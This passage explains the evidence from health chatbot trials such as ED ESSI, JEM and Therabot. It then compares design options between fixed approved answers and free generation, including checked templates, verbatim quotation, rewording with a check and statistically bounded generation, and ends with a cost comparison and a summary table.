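Some of the best evidence on whether either kind of system helps people comes from randomised trials of health chatbots. ED ESSI is a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment in Australia. Recovered patients and health professionals helped design it, and they considered prewritten replies the safest option.

Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, randomly assigned 60 people to a 30-minute session with the chatbot ED ESSI or to web pages on the same topics that took about as long to read. Over the next three months, eating-disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group, with small to moderate effects. By the end, 28 of the 30 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 of 30 in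 the other group. Everyone knew their group, which may have influenced their questionnaire answers.

JEM, a scripted chatbot from the same research group, gives information about body image and eating disorders. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports 230 survey responses from its first six months in each country. About 92% of respondents said they had found what they were looking for. But the survey was voluntary, and the two services logged over 8,000 sessions in that time. People who gave up in frustration were probably less likely to respond. The study also had no control group. Users reported no harm, but this is weak evidence because the service was anonymous and nobody monitored it.

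If JEM can't match a typed message, it responds that it is a simple bot, directs the user to its buttons and lists contacts for crisis services. This is a better fallback than a bare apology, because the user may be in danger that the software hasn't recognised. The researchers acknowledge that people often find scripted chatbots less flexible than those built on language models, and suggest that future versions might combine the two.

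Therabot is a chatbot that writes its own replies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining it, so a carefully made generative chatbot isn't necessarily cheaper than a scripted one. *The Digital Mirror* reports that Therabot's 2025 trial had 210 participants with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at eight weeks.

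Ranking Therabot and ED ESSI by these results would be a mistake because the trials were so different. ED ESSI's users were already waiting for treatment for an eating disorder. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the corresponding group in the Therabot trial was at high risk but had no established disorder. ED ESSI was tested over half an hour and Therabot over four weeks. ED ESSI also faced a harder comparison, since its control group received useful information while Therabot's only waited. Both trials suggest that the chatbot was better than its alternative, but neither shows whether prewritten or generated replies work better.

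In a 2026 pilot, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots generate their replies, so the pilot doesn't settle the choice between selection and generation either. There is still no trial that assigns similar people to scripted and generated versions of the same programme.

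Trials of this size also reveal little about rare harm. Even if none of ED ESSI's 30 users had been harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 10%.

### Designs between selection and generation

Several designs give a model some freedom over the wording while keeping part of the control that a fixed set provides.

In a template with checked slots, code fills each slot from a closed list or a trusted record, so the user can see only approved wording and permitted values. A permitted value can still be wrong for that user. For example, "Your next tablet is due at 18:00" would pass the check even if she should take the tablet at 20:00.

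With **verbatim quotation**, a program finds passages in approved documents and shows them word for word. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. Every word it quotes comes from a paper, so it can't invent a result.

A system that only quotes can still quote the wrong part. Recski and colleagues compared the text that several models chose as most relevant in 100 passages with the text that people chose. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on word-level F1, which is high only if a model picks most of the words that people picked and few others. The task is hard even for people, and the score is a rough guide because there were only 20 different queries. Quoting can also remove a lot of context. In one case, the annotators reduced a 4,700-character description to a single 92-character sentence.

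Quotations can read abruptly, so a developer may let a model write sentences to link them. This weakens the guarantee of approved answers, because a linking sentence can undermine a quotation that is accurate. If the model writes "One small glass is usually fine, but the official advice is:" before "Do not drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets", the customer may decide to drink. It is safer to choose the links from an approved list of neutral phrases, such as "On driving:" and "On missed doses:".

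A looser variant uses quotation only as a step towards an answer. *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prompts a model to extract the relevant sentences and then write an answer from them, or to return "No Answer" if it finds none. This may keep the model closer to its sources, but it doesn't restrict what the model can write. The operator could at least use code to confirm that the extracted sentences match the documents, then show them below the answer.

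**Rewording followed by a check.** A selector picks an approved answer, a model rewords it for the user, and a second program checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If the check fails, the system shows the original. Suppose the model changes the meaning of 5% of answers and the check catches 90% of those changes. Users would then see 0.5% of answers with an altered meaning, or about six a day in a service that handles 1,200 messages a day. The operator can measure this rate but can't guarantee that it is zero.

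The check must confirm that the approved answer supports every claim and that nothing important from the approved answer is missing. A program that only looks for unsupported claims will pass "These tablets can make you drowsy", although the approved answer goes on to tell the user not to drive.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares deleting an unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. Replacement is the most attractive option for an operator with approved answers, because people have already read the replacement text. Deleting a claim may leave a sentence that makes no sense, and a rewritten claim has to be checked again.

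The operator can avoid most of this by doing the rewording before launch. A model could write five versions of each answer in different tones, and reviewers could approve the good ones. The full guarantee would then apply to the approved versions. For a 2,000-answer set, reviewers would have to read 10,000 texts, but only once, apart from later updates.

**Exact checks on parts of an answer.** Even when a model writes freely, code can guarantee some details. Yelp's engineers found that their model often invented web links, so their program now verifies that every link in a reply comes from one of the retrieved articles. A pharmacy could check numbers the same way. This would catch an invented dose, but it would miss a change from "two tablets every four hours" to "four tablets every two hours", because both numbers are in the source.

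**Generation with a statistical guarantee.** *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the average risk of a model's output. As the model writes, a second model, called a guardrail, scores the risk of the text at the end of each claim. If the risk is too high, the program deletes that claim and has the model try again. If the model keeps producing risky claims, the program slightly changes the model's internal state to make it write something different.

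The risk of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y),$$

where $G(\text{safe} \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the guardrail gives to the reply being safe. The developer runs the system on a set of test prompts, averages the risk and calculates an upper bound $\hat{r}$ such that

$$P(\text{true average risk} \le \hat{r}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With 1,000 prompts, an average score of 0.02 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is a little over 3%. If every score were zero, it would be about 0.3%, the same as for a clean sample of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.

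Kang and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models with prompts designed to break their safeguards. When they set a risk limit of 10%, the measured risk stayed below it in every configuration they tried. With stored intermediate results, the method took less than five seconds per reply, while writing ten replies and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds.

However, the bound applies to the guardrail's scores, not to actual harm, and guardrails can disagree widely. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three guardrails judge the same answers about financial crime. ShieldGemma marked 0.8% as unsafe and WildGuard marked 23%. A developer could therefore get a much lower certified risk just by choosing a more lenient guardrail. A guardrail that looks for violence or hate would presumably also miss a wrong dose. The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test, and an attacker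 can choose different ones. The bound is still better than an untested promise for an operator who could accept a small, measured rate of bad replies, but it can't replace a lookup table if a single bad reply would be unacceptable.

### Matching the design to the use

The earlier costs for refusals and wrong answers can help with the choice. In the example with the high threshold, the selector refused 380 of 1,000 questions and answered 50 wrongly. Suppose that a generator would refuse only 100 of them but answer 72 wrongly. If a refusal costs 1 and a wrong answer costs $c$, the selector is better when

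$$380 + 50c < 100 + 72c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 12.7 \text{ or so.}$$

The generator would suit a shop that considers a wrong answer about three times as bad as a refusal, but a pharmacy that considers it 50 times as bad should keep the selector. The calculation probably favours the generator because it treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. Reviewers can find the worst sentence in an approved set by reading it, but they can't know how bad a generator's answers might be.

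A service can combine both designs, using fixed answers for questions about doses and emergencies and letting a model write answers to questions about opening hours and deliveries. The component that sorts the messages then needs as much testing as a selector, and it should send any message it can't classify confidently to the fixed answers.

| Design | What is still guaranteed | Stakes it suits | Range of questions | Refusals |
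|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Users see only approved text | Serious injury, legal liability or the words of a witness | Narrow and predictable | Many, so users need somewhere else to turn |
| Templates with checked slots | Approved wording and permitted values | High, if the values come from reliable records | Narrow, with details that differ between users | Many |
| Verbatim quotation with approved links | Every quoted word is in the source | High, if readers can judge the context, as lawyers and researchers can | As wide as the documents | Some |
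| Rewording approved before launch | Users see only approved text | As for fixed answers | As for fixed answers | Many |
| Rewording during use, with a check | Nothing about the wording, though the original is available if the check fails | Moderate, where tone matters and users can correct a mistake | As for fixed answers | Many |
| Generation with a statistical bound | A limit on the average guardrail score, for prompts like those in the test | Moderate, if the guardrail detects the harms that matter | Wide | Few to some, depending on the limit |
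| Generation from approved documents | Only the details that code checks exactly, such as links | Low, where users can easily put a mistake right | Wide, including questions that combine facts | Few |
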